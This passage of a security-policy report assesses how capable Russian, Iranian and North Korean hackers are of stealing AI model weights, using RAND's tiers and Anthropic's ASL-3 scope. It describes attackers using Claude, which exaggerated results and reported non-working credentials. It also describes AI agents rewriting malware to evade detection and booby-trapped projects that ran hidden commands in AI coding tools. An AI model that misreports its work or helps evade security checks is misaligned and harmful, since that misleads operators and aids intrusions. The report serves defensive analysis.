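Another North Korean group compromised a much more widely used piece of software in 2026. Axios (unrelated to the news outlet) is a free package that programmers use to send requests over the internet, and its main version is typically downloaded more than 100 million times a week. For about three hours on 31 March, anyone who installed either of two new releases also installed a back door. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group that Google's analysts link to North Korea. They recognised the back door as an updated version of one the group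 had used before, and they found connections from a VPN server it had also used.

CrowdStrike also attributed the attack to a North Korea-linked group, which it calls Stardust Chollima, but only with moderate confidence, according to VPNCentral's *North Korea-linked hackers likely used the Axios npm compromise*. Google tracks the Bybit thieves under a different label, UNC4899, which suggests that North Korea has more than one team able to do this kind of work.

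The attackers prepared carefully. Jason Saayman, the package's lead maintainer, published an account of their preparation, which Solar Designer (2026) shared with other security specialists in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. The Hacker News (2026) quotes him as saying that the attackers posed as the founder of a well-known company, copied the company's identity and invited him to a real Slack workspace with its branding, where supposed colleagues shared LinkedIn posts. They then held a video meeting with him that showed a fake error message, and gained access to his computer.

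OpenAI was among the organisations affected. An automated process it used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the malicious releases, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to a certificate that shows Apple's systems and customers that an application comes from OpenAI. A thief with that certificate could have made fake versions of ChatGPT look genuine, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) by the news site Axios. OpenAI concluded from the order in which the steps ran that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, but replaced it anyway. The company found no evidence that anyone had reached user data or its intellectual property.

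The attack on axios therefore put North Korean code inside an AI developer's software build process, at least briefly. Nothing indicates that the hackers specifically targeted OpenAI or got any closer to its weights, so the attack would not count as a success under RAND's scoring.

OC3 also fits the axios operation best. The deception took patience, but a small professional team could manage it, and no known step needed state resources. Larsen and colleagues report that a group called TeamPCP had corrupted several other software packages in the preceding weeks, including LiteLLM, which programmers use to connect to AI models, and that the stolen credentials were used in extortion schemes. If extortionists can run a similar attack, it is hard to argue that this one required a state. Confidence in this placement is moderate because the number of people behind the deception remains unknown.

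The axios attack differed from SolarWinds mostly in the attackers' patience. The SVR tested its access with harmless code for months, and its back door then went unnoticed for most of a year. Defenders found the malicious axios releases within hours. A fast attack can suit a thief who needs only one cryptocurrency transfer, but it suits a weight thief less well, because frontier weights can take up terabytes and moving them undetected may take days or longer.

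Earlier cases show that North Korea can do more than steal money quickly. In 2023, the security company Mandiant found that North Korean hackers had corrupted 3CX's phone software after a 3CX employee installed another program they had already corrupted. Mandiant had never before seen one supply-chain attack lead to another. In 2016, hackers whom South Korea identified as North Korean took about 235 gigabytes of documents, including war plans, from the South Korean military. The military's internal network was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but someone had left a connection in place. The 2016 case probably deserves OC4 because it was a large theft from a well-guarded target, though the defender's mistake made it much easier.

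OC5 is harder to support for North Korea. South Korea's intelligence service put the North's cyber forces at about 8,400 people in 2024, so a single operation with 1,000 specialists would take almost an eighth of them. The leadership could order that if it badly wanted one target. The stronger objection is that OC5 also requires expertise years ahead of the field and access built up over decades, and the public evidence shows neither. North Korean hackers have used zero-days, including one in Google's Chrome browser in 2024, but RAND gives OC3 attackers a good chance of finding individual zero-days too. North Korea's other well-known method, getting its own workers hired under false identities, fits the scale badly and needs separate treatment.

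### Iran's disruption and longer intrusions

Iranian operations range from very crude to fairly demanding. In late 2023, hackers affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard Corps took over at least 75 industrial controllers, including some at American water utilities. They mostly looked for devices exposed to the internet with a default password or no password. This operation can be placed at OC1 or OC2 with high confidence, even though a military organisation backed it.

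The security company Fortinet reported in 2025 that Iranian state-sponsored hackers had spent nearly two years inside a provider of critical infrastructure in the Middle East, from at least May 2023 to February 2025, with signs of access as early as 2021. They entered with stolen login details, installed several custom back doors and worked through a divided network towards its more restricted parts. When the victim began to remove them, they tried to return by other routes. The length of the operation and the range of custom tools exceed what RAND describes for OC3. OC4 is plausible, but with only low to moderate confidence, because Fortinet doesn't say how many people were involved and a small team could maintain such access for a long time.

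The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that the Iranian hackers who attacked the Albanian government in 2022 had entered its network about 14 months before they began to destroy data. That is as long as Nevo's estimate for SolarWinds, but SolarWinds was harder because the SVR managed dozens of intrusions at once, while the Iranians entered one government's network through a software flaw that had been public since 2019.

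Iran has also combined hacking with military force. During its war with Israel in June 2025, Iranian hackers used a compromised server to watch live footage from security cameras in Jerusalem, days before missiles struck the city, according to Amazon's threat-intelligence team. Breaking into cameras is easy, so the hacking itself was OC2 or OC3 work. Passing the footage to people who aim missiles, if that happened, requires coordination across a state, and on RAND's scale that kind of support starts at OC4.

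The best-known operation since the war of February 2026 began is the attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. In March, a group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility for disrupting the company's systems around the world. Western researchers link Handala to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The attackers reportedly used Stryker's own device-management software to erase employees' computers and phones. If so, the main obstacle was gaining access to an administrator's account. An attack of that kind fits OC3, but confidence in this placement is low to moderate because Handala has a motive to exaggerate what it did.

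Wartime attacks of this kind are poor evidence of Iran's upper limit. A government that wants to frighten an enemy chooses operations that people will notice, whereas stealing weights requires stealth. Any covert intrusion that Iran began during the war may not be discovered for years. Its most demanding known operations are therefore still the long intrusions that began before 2026, and these are weaker evidence for OC4 than the North Korean cases.

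### Published rankings of national cyber power

Two published rankings give a rough cross-check. Harvard's *National Cyber Power Index* of 2022, from the Belfer Center, ranked the United States first among 30 countries, China second, Russia third and Iran tenth, with North Korea outside the top ten. The index combines what each government appears to want with its capabilities, across eight goals that include surveillance, defence, commerce and shaping international rules. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, sorted 15 countries into three tiers, with the United States alone in the first, Russia and China in the second, and Iran and North Korea in the third. Its criteria cover offensive capability as well as areas such as strategy, domestic security, digital industry and international influence. Both rankings, like the documented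 cases, put Russia well ahead of Iran and North Korea. Neither measures how large or skilled a single operation a country could mount. The Harvard index leaves Israel out of its top ten, which would be strange if it measured offensive skill. North Korea also loses points for its weak digital economy, which has little bearing on its ability to rob a foreign company.

### How hidden operations distort the placements

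All of these placements depend on operations that someone discovered, attributed and chose to disclose, and the best operations are the least likely to be among them. Nevo and colleagues cite their experts' warning that most such attacks stay secret, and note that even the advanced intruders whom defenders do find have mostly gone undetected for years.

The SolarWinds breach shows how easily a major operation can stay hidden. FireEye, a company that investigates intrusions, discovered it only because the attackers had broken into FireEye itself. Almost 100 people worked on the case, and they found the back door by taking apart a SolarWinds update containing 18,000 files after they had run out of other leads. Senator Marco Rubio observed at a Senate hearing that the operation might still have been running if FireEye had not followed up an odd event on its own network. Without that discovery,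 the best public evidence for Russia's capability would be considerably weaker.

The bias affects some countries more than others. Victims notice when their cryptocurrency is stolen or their computers are erased, and anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency on a public ledger. Espionage can go unnoticed because the victim still has everything it had before, so the public evidence probably understates the SVR more than it understates North Korea's thieves. It may also understate North Korean and Iranian espionage, which gets less attention than those countries' more conspicuous attacks.

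Victims and security companies may, however, overstate an attacker's skill, as Graham suspected in the case of SolarWinds. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that companies also often play down the effects of a theft, and the same victim can do both. Attributions can be wrong too, although those in the main cases here have strong support from governments or from more than one company.

The table gives ranges because of this uncertainty. Routine work means what a state does regularly against many targets. Top-priority work means the most demanding operation it could plausibly mount if its leaders put one target, such as a frontier model, above nearly everything else. The lower end of each top-priority range is based on documented operations, and the upper end allows for hidden ones.

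Russia's range includes OC5 because SolarWinds came close to that level and Russia's large intelligence services have long experience of spying and physical operations. The ranges for North Korea and Iran stop at OC4 because no known operation by either country comes near the OC5 definition. That limit is a judgement about what is plausible, and a single newly disclosed operation could overturn it.

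| State | Routine work | Top-priority work | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | OC3 to OC4 | OC4 to OC5 | SolarWinds, Microsoft email intrusion, attempt in The Hague | High for OC4, moderate for OC5 |
| North Korea | OC2 to OC3 | OC3 to OC4 | Bybit, axios, 3CX, theft from the South Korean military | High for OC3, moderate for OC4, low that OC5 is out of reach |
| Iran | OC1 to OC3 | OC3 to OC4 | Middle East infrastructure intrusion, Albania, Stryker | High for OC3, low to moderate for OC4, low to moderate that OC5 is out of reach |
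| China (for comparison) | OC3 to OC4 | OC4 to OC5 | Salt Typhoon, size of workforce, supply of software flaws | High for OC4, moderate to high for OC5 |
| United States and Israel (for comparison) | Probably OC4 | OC5 | Stuxnet | High for OC5, low for routine work |

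## Where a single fixed scale misplaces these states

A single OC number for a country is useful only if two assumptions hold: attackers who are stronger at one kind of attack are at least as strong at the others, and attackers' ranking changes slowly enough that RAND's 2024 estimates are still roughly right two years later. North Korea's practice of getting its own workers hired abroad is the clearest problem for the first assumption, and attackers' use of AI is the clearest problem for the second.

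### North Korea's hired workers

The scheme starts when a North Korean programmer, who may be living in North Korea, China or Russia, applies for a remote job under a stolen or invented identity. If the company hires him, it sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it switched on and connected. The programmer controls the laptop over the internet, does the job and passes on the salary. Investigators call a house full of such laptops a laptop farm.

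The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) says there are thousands of these workers and estimates that the North Korean government keeps 85 to 90 percent of what they earn. As employers have become better at spotting them, the workers have paid Americans to do more, including attending interviews, appearing on camera and giving fingerprints or urine samples.

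RAND scores candidate placement, which means getting an agent hired, at 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4. A score of 1 gives a criminal syndicate (OC3) at most a 20 percent chance of placing a useful agent. North Korea's routine operations otherwise fit OC2 or OC3, but it gets workers hired constantly. The security company CrowdStrike found that North Korean workers had got into more than 320 companies in the year to mid-2025, 220 percent more than the year before, according to Fortune (2025). Of the intrusions CrowdStrike saw in the following year, the group behind the scheme accounted for 55 percent of those by states and 44 percent of those against technology companies, according to the company's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). Those percentages measure how common the scheme is, not how much harm it does.

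CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion* gives a range of $350 million to $800 million a year for the income as of 2024. The US Treasury's figure for 2024 is nearly $800 million, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported.

The costs are low. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) describes a network that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. Its six American helpers received a total of nearly $700,000, or less than $7,000 per company, which is below RAND's $10,000 limit for an OC2 operation. The per-company figure excludes the workers' training and living costs, but the scheme brought in more than $5 million, so the victims in effect paid for the operation.

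Prosecutors have not stopped the scheme. In October 2026 they charged 14 more people over a network that took $3 million from 70 US employers (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). In July, an FBI official disclosed that a North Korean had been doing remote contract work inside a US federal agency (Critical Start, *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*).

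### Whether the scheme contradicts RAND's score

The scheme is large, but its success rate appears low. The identity-management company Okta tracked more than 130 false identities through over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies. Conant and Tilley (2025) reported in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, with some caution about the figure, that at most 10 percent of the candidates reached a follow-up interview. The chance of getting a job from any one interview was presumably lower still, well within the 0 to 20 percent range for a score of 1.

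RAND's score may therefore be right for a single application, but the scheme works because applications take little effort. Proof's *1,000 Companies in 3 Months* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that one North Korean cell applied to more than 1,000 companies in three months and that some of its members got jobs.

Only a few companies hold frontier weights, so a weight thief can't spread applications over 1,000 companies, but it can apply to the same company many times under different names. If each application had a 1 percent chance of success, 100 of them would give a 63 percent chance of at least one job (1 − 0.99^100). The true figure would be lower, because a company that catches one false applicant will look for others. Still, RAND scores whole operations, and its definitions don't limit an operation to one application.

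Getting hired is also not enough to steal the weights, because few remote contractors at an AI developer could get access to them. Conant and Tilley add that the workers have historically been less technically sophisticated than North Korea's espionage and ransomware hackers, but they see early signs of workers using their access for data theft and extortion. The government could also hand a worker's access to a more skilled team.

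Even a worker who only wants the salary can leak secrets. The FBI says these workers almost always take data, because most of them have orders to record their screens as proof of work. A screen recording can't hold terabytes of weights, but it could show parts of a model's architecture, a training method or a password.

AI companies are among the targets, though the known cases are all some distance from frontier weights:

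- Conant and Tilley found a marked rise since mid-2023 in interviews at companies that build or use AI. They think the workers were probably following the growth in AI jobs and had not singled out AI companies.
- In early 2024, a worker in the network that the Justice Department prosecuted took export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.
- In November 2025, the security firm Validin discovered a fake job portal aimed at people applying to major US AI companies, according to CNN's *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* (2025). The operators wanted access to applicants' computers before they started work. Validin's chief executive knew of no victims at the time, ABC 17 News reported.
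- The head of an AI security start-up nearly fell for an applicant with a fake LinkedIn profile and an AI-generated résumé, according to ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026). The link to North Korea is only a suspicion.

These cases don't fit a single ranking. Russia is ahead of North Korea on most kinds of attack, but the FBI says North Korea is the only country that devotes national-level organisation and talent to infiltrating Western companies through employment fraud. The single ranking fails even though Russia could probably build something similar if it wanted to, because RAND's scores include willingness as well as ability.

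RAND does tell readers to adapt their defences where an attacker differs from its tier. A company following this advice would treat North Korea as an OC3 attacker that is unusually good at placing its people inside companies, and would adopt defences against planted employees earlier than SL4, where RAND introduces them. That would deal with most of the problem. But the advice helps only people who know about the exception, which is lost when somebody shortens "OC3, except for hiring" to "OC3".

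Deciding which tier the scheme belongs to is harder. The network in the Justice Department case spent an OC2 amount per company, used about as many people as an OC3 operation and relied on the protection of a government that will not arrest the workers, which is part of the OC4 definition. If the scheme counts as OC3, RAND's OC3 score of 1 looks too low, at least if the scores reflect the most capable actor in each tier. If it counts as OC4, the score of 3 looks about right, but then an operation can reach OC4 with less than a tenth of that tier's budget.

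Splitting the vector in two would help. Remote placement by fraud takes few resources, and a company can block much of it by meeting people in person and checking their identity repeatedly. Placing a trained agent in the office, with a cover story that survives a background check, is far more difficult and fits RAND's scores better. The division is not perfectly clean, because stand-ins may now meet employers face to face on a worker's behalf, according to a July warning from a group of governments, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026).

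### Profiles by type of attack

Each of the three states has uneven capabilities. The table rates them on RAND's nine groups of attack vectors. The ratings are judgements based on public cases, and "little known" means that public evidence is lacking, which only weakly suggests that the state lacks the capability.

| Group of vectors | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Strong: custom malware for computers and phones | Moderate: mostly known flaws | Strong: has used zero-days |
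| Compromising credentials | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Undermining access control | Strong: forged cloud logins in SolarWinds | Little known | Little known |
| Bypassing the main security system | Moderate: a poorly protected test account at Microsoft | Moderate: default passwords on industrial controllers | Moderate: a stray link into South Korea's military network |
| AI-specific attacks | Little known | Little known | Moderate: corrupted AI software packages |
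| Unusual access to data or networks | Strong: hotel Wi-Fi, close-range wireless attacks | Limited: hacked security cameras | Limited |
| Physical access | Strong in Europe, uncertain in the US | Moderate in the Middle East | Weak |
| Supply chain | Strong: SolarWinds | Moderate: break-ins through service providers | Strong: 3CX, Bybit, axios |
| Human intelligence | Strong, but weaker since 2022 | Moderate: recruitment and pressure on relatives | Strong for remote placement, weak otherwise |

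An overall rating of OC3 to OC4 hides two North Korean strengths that matter to an AI developer: placing workers in remote jobs and tampering with the software that AI engineers use. CrowdStrike says the group it blames for the axios attack also corrupted 131 AI framework packages. In January and February 2026, the group behind the hiring scheme circulated programming projects that ran hidden commands when a developer opened them in an AI-based coding tool. The group was targeting cryptocurrency companies, but AI developers use similar tools.

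The same rating overstates what North Korea can do in person. It has no embassy in the United States, only a mission to the United Nations in New York. Much of its physical presence in the country consists of people it hired online to keep laptops running in their homes, and they are unlikely to break into a data centre.

Rating Russia as OC5 may overstate its current ability to get an agent into an American AI company. RAND scores all five human intelligence vectors at 5 for OC5, and Russia has the experience to justify this. In 2010 the FBI arrested ten Russian agents, several of whom had lived in the United States under false identities for years. US authorities also deported a Russian software tester at Microsoft in connection with the case. But European countries expelled around 400 suspected Russian intelligence officers after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russian services have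 since relied more on people they recruit online.

A single score for Iran mainly hides geography. CrowdStrike's regional lists of the most active attackers for the year to June 2026 include Iranian groups only under the Middle East. Iran does have some reach outside the region through people. US prosecutors charged Monica Witt, a former US Air Force counterintelligence specialist who defected to Iran in 2013, with helping Iranian hackers target her former colleagues. Iranian authorities have also harassed relatives of journalists at the BBC's Persian service, and they could put the same pressure on an engineer with family in Iran. RAND scores bribery and extortion at 4 for both OC3 and OC4, so for these vectors it hardly matters which of the two tiers Iran is in.

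### Evidence that AI is moving the tiers

RAND's tiers describe how capable an operation is, so if ten people with AI agents can match 100 people working for a year, they are running an OC4 operation. More attackers can now meet the same definition. One could instead keep the resources fixed and raise the scores, since $1 million now buys a better attack than it did in 2024. Either way, a list that matches countries to tiers goes out of date.

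Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on attackers who used its Claude models, makes the strongest claim that this is already happening. Anthropic concluded that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals, and wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". If so, it will be harder to place states in tiers by examining their operations, because an elaborate intrusion no longer implies a large team.

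Its main example is a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds hack and the theft of Microsoft's email. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents registered internet domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and when one did, they rewrote the malware and tested it until it was no longer detected. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

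The operation was broad as well as fast. The group compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to reach guests' devices. It took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. A group that steals AI software for drones could plausibly be interested in other AI technology.

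This case provides little evidence about Russia's upper limit. Midnight Blizzard could already run dozens of intrusions at once in 2020, without modern AI. AI seems to have reduced the skilled labour each intrusion takes, so a state that can already mount OC4 operations will probably mount more of them.

Weaker attackers stand to gain more from AI. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated search for software flaws produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. For direct access to zero-days at scale, RAND gives OC2 a score of 1, OC3 a 2 and OC4 a 4. Nevo gave the example of an attacker with 50 or 100 zero-days who could overwhelm layered defences, and at a dozen a month the students would reach 50 in about four months. Many of their findings may have been false alarms or of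 little use, so the comparison probably overstates their ability. But if even a quarter were real, the two students were doing work that RAND considered difficult for a criminal syndicate.

Criminals have become faster. Hackers whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than 2,100 sets of cloud login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

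An earlier case shows the limits better. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people made the main decisions. It also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the operators had to check them. If "a handful" means about five, the campaign succeeded against about one target in six. That rate is good enough for a spy agency with a long list of targets, but poor for a thief who needs to get into one of a few AI developers. Models have improved considerably since then, and Anthropic reports that the same way of working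 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

The evidence on Iran and North Korea is more limited, and most of it concerns deception. CrowdStrike judged that the group behind North Korea's hiring scheme made the most advanced use of generative AI it had seen, creating fake companies with websites, email systems and GitHub accounts. The cell that the Wall Street Journal traced used AI to write résumés, supply answers during live interviews and change faces on video calls. In February 2026 Google reported that another North Korean group had used its Gemini model to research employees at defence and security companies, including their job roles and salaries.

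Google found in January 2025 that Iranian state hackers used Gemini more than those of any other country, for tasks such as researching targets and writing phishing messages. It saw productivity gains at that time but no new capabilities. Anthropic's September 2026 report also includes cases tied to Iran, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. None of this public evidence shows Iran using AI for an intrusion as demanding as the Russian one.

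Most of these findings come from companies that see only part of what attackers do. Anthropic describes its cases as unusually notable, not typical, and it cannot observe attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Nobody has measured how the same groups would have performed without AI. A broader Anthropic study covers 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent within a year, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Is Handing Hackers Tools That Once Belonged to Elite Attackers*. The trend supports the individual cases, though a change in which accounts Anthropic caught could explain some of it.

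### What AI can and cannot add to a weaker state

RAND's definition of OC4 has several parts, and AI helps with some much more than others.

| Part of the OC4 definition | How much AI can supply |
|---|---|
| 100 people: hacking skills | Most of it: finding flaws, writing malware, moving through networks, sorting stolen data |
| 100 people: spying and physical skills | Little: AI can write messages and disguise a face on video, but it can't meet a recruit or enter a building |
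| A year of work | Some: technical steps shrink from weeks to hours, but winning a person's trust still takes time |
| Up to $10 million | Some: fewer salaries and less need to buy tools |
| Vast infrastructure | Some: AI agents can set up servers quickly, but not replace access built up over years |
| Legal cover | None |
| Interception of communications | None directly, though AI can help hackers break into telephone companies |

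Russia, Iran and North Korea already have several things that AI cannot supply. All three protect their hackers from arrest and run intelligence services with people trained to recruit others. A criminal gang with the same technical skill usually has neither advantage. AI should therefore bring a weaker state closer to OC4 than it brings a gang, because the state's main shortage is skilled technical labour.

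Interception is a partial exception. Iran and North Korea control their domestic telephone and internet networks, but little of a Californian company's traffic passes through those networks.

RAND's feasibility scores allow a rough estimate of how much AI could narrow the gaps between tiers. Of the 30 points that separate OC3 (a syndicate) from OC4 (a standard state operation), 17 come from digital attacks, AI-specific attacks and supply chains, where AI can do much of the work. The other 13 come from human intelligence, physical access and unusual ways into networks. Only 10 of the 30 points between OC4 and OC5 (a top-priority state operation) come from the categories where AI helps most. AI could thus close more than half of the first gap but only about a third of the second. These are generous upper limits, since they assume that AI erases every difference in those categories.

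On this basis, North Korea can probably already run OC4-level attacks that depend on software and deception, and Iran may be able to soon, if it can't already. AI alone is much less likely to take either of them to OC5. AI may change the number of attacks they can run more than it changes their tier. If a state has enough specialists for four OC4 operations a year, and AI lets 25 people do what used to take 100, the state could attempt up to 16 a year, as long as the operations did not depend on scarce agents or physical access. AI could also narrow China's lead over North Korea and Iran. China's reporting law gives it early knowledge of flaws, which is less of an advantage if a rival can find plenty of its own.

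### Whether defenders gain as much

AI developers can use their own best models before anyone else, an advantage few other targets share. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against harmful hacking. A developer can search its own code for flaws with a stronger model than its attackers have, before releasing that model to anyone. It would lose this advantage if someone stole that model's weights.

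After a flaw is found, however, someone still has to write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on flaws with a public working demonstration came within 48 hours of that demonstration. CrowdStrike notes that this trend began before AI was widely used to find flaws, and expects AI to shorten the time further. An attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated, so equal improvements in finding flaws favour the attacker until defenders can install fixes just as fast.

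Defences that rely on recognising known malware have weakened the most. When a security company identified a spy group's tools, the group used to spend time and money building new ones. Anthropic argues that agents that rebuild malware automatically shift this burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory".

AI helps less with hiring, because the evidence about applicants is ambiguous. The FBI warns that no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean worker and that aggressive screening is unusually likely to flag honest employees. It recommends combining many weak signals and checking identities throughout a person's employment. Software can help with that, but applicants can also use AI to improve their disguises.

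Some of the measures RAND recommended in 2024 do not require the defender to recognise the attacker. They include giving fewer people access to the weights, keeping the weights on isolated networks and physically limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. Leaking a one-terabyte model over a connection limited to a few gigabytes a day would take most of a year, whether a person or an AI agent controls the server at the other end.

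## How Anthropic's standards divide state attackers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adopted one of these measures in May 2025 by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The limit is one of more than 100 controls it introduced to meet its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. The standard is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which lists the attackers that the controls should stop and those they don't have to stop.

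### Which attackers the standard covers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy then sorts the attackers:

- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some insiders, and state-sponsored programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques".
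- **Out of scope:** state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example through a new attack chain or a compromised insider, and about ten non-state groups that have a state's backing or similar resources and can build new attack chains from zero-days.

An attack chain is a series of steps, often using several software flaws, that takes an attacker to the target.

Anthropic names no country and none of the groups, which it has numbered at about ten since October 2024. That figure is probably out of date, since even the two undergraduates in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report appear to have found zero-days with AI's help. Every criminal group outside those ten or so stays in scope, whatever methods it uses. The standard therefore gets harder to meet as AI puts new attack chains within reach of more criminals, even if its wording stays the same.

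ASL-3 covers roughly RAND's OC1 to OC3. The main difference is that RAND counts a well-placed insider as OC3, while Anthropic excludes such insiders from ASL-3.

Anthropic has also described the boundary in ways that don't quite match the policy. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the standard took effect, puts "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups" in scope but excludes nation-state attackers and anyone at the level of an advanced persistent threat (APT). An APT is an organised group, usually working for a state, that stays inside a network for a long time. Read literally, the exclusion could apply to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind SolarWinds, which is also known as APT29. It could do so even when the group tries common passwords on thousands of companies, which the policy covers. The policy should take priority, since the activation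 report reprints its text as the standard to meet. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic described the controls as aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors", and anyone who read only that might think the standard ignored states.

### How known operations would fall

The policy sorts state programs by what they do, so Russia, Iran and North Korea each have operations in both categories. The table shows where some known operations would fall if the attackers had used the same method against Anthropic.

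| Operation | How the attackers reached victims | Position under version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: GRU password guessing, 2019 to 2021 | Tried passwords at hundreds of organisations worldwide | In scope |
| Russia: Microsoft email | Tried common passwords on a few accounts at one company | Probably out |
| Russia: SolarWinds | Reached 18,000 organisations, then chose some of them | Out, at least once the SVR had chosen |
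| Iran: industrial controllers | Looked for any exposed device with a default password or none | In scope |
| Iran: Middle East infrastructure | Spent nearly two years inside one provider with custom tools | Out |
| North Korea: axios package | Reached anyone who installed a corrupted release | Probably in scope |
| North Korea: Bybit | Deceived a developer at the exchange's supplier | Out |

The Microsoft case is uncertain because Anthropic explains "non-targeted" as "not novel attack chains", and guessing passwords is far from novel. But the exclusion covers any state program that specifically targets the company, and the Russian hackers were looking for what Microsoft knew about them. A simple, familiar attack can therefore be out of scope because of who launched it and why. The controls would probably still stop such an attack, as the exclusion means only that Anthropic does not commit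 to stopping the attacker.

The distinction is also hard to apply during an attack. A security team that sees a few failed logins can't tell whether the attacker is trying the same thing on a thousand other companies. An operation can also start broadly and become targeted later, as SolarWinds did, so a company that stops the broad phase might never learn that it had been selected for the targeted phase.

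### Whether the reason holds for all three states

Anthropic's stated reason for excluding targeted state attacks is that testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This reason concerns what the thief could do with the weights, regardless of hacking skill. It follows from one of the dangers that ASL-3 addresses, which is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A government that already employs weapons scientists gains little from such help.

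For a model of that kind, the reason is plausible for all three states, because none of them needs undergraduate-level help. The US State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea run offensive biological weapons programs and that Iran has not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive use. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons, and Russia has used a nerve agent in an assassination attempt abroad.

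As models improve, the reason applies less equally to the three states. A model that can make an average team of scientists nearly as good as the best would presumably help Iran and North Korea more than Russia, which inherited the Soviet Union's large weapons programs. Excluding Iran and North Korea would then become unsafe sooner than excluding Russia, even though they have weaker hacking records, and a ranking by hacking skill alone would miss this.

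"Harm" also has a narrow meaning here. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations only as a capability for further study, with no security requirement attached. Yet the Russian-speaking group that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard used ordinary Claude accounts to automate much of its work. A stolen copy would give such a group the same help without monitoring or the risk of a ban. That would very likely add to a state's ability to do harm, but only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the good open-weight models states can already run.

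The argument also assumes that the thief keeps the weights. If North Korea sold a copy to a criminal or terrorist group, the model would reach the people ASL-3 is supposed to stop from getting it. No such sale is publicly known, but North Korea steals for revenue more than Russia or Iran does, so this weakness matters most in its case.

### The threshold for moderately resourced states

Anthropic came close to separating states by strength in March 2025, when version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy added a capability threshold called CBRN-4. The threshold covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that have expert teams develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a working definition, Anthropic asked whether the model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed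 bioweapons team.

Anthropic gave no examples of a moderately resourced state. Iran and North Korea are obvious candidates, and Russia is a weaker one. But the phrase describes weapons programs, and a state with a mediocre biology program could still have excellent hackers.

Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require an ASL-4 Security Standard, which it promised to describe later. The policy indicated what ASL-4 would involve only under a different threshold, where it said the standard would protect against theft by "state-level adversaries". So Anthropic distinguished between states when it considered who would gain from a model, but not when it chose which attackers to defend against. CBRN-4 alone might have justified less than defence against every state. If only moderately resourced programs would gain from the model, security has to stop the best hackers among those states, who on the public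 evidence reach OC4 but not OC5.

Anthropic never defined ASL-4. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped the level in February 2026, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. The new version also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and split chemical and biological weapons into "novel" and "non-novel".

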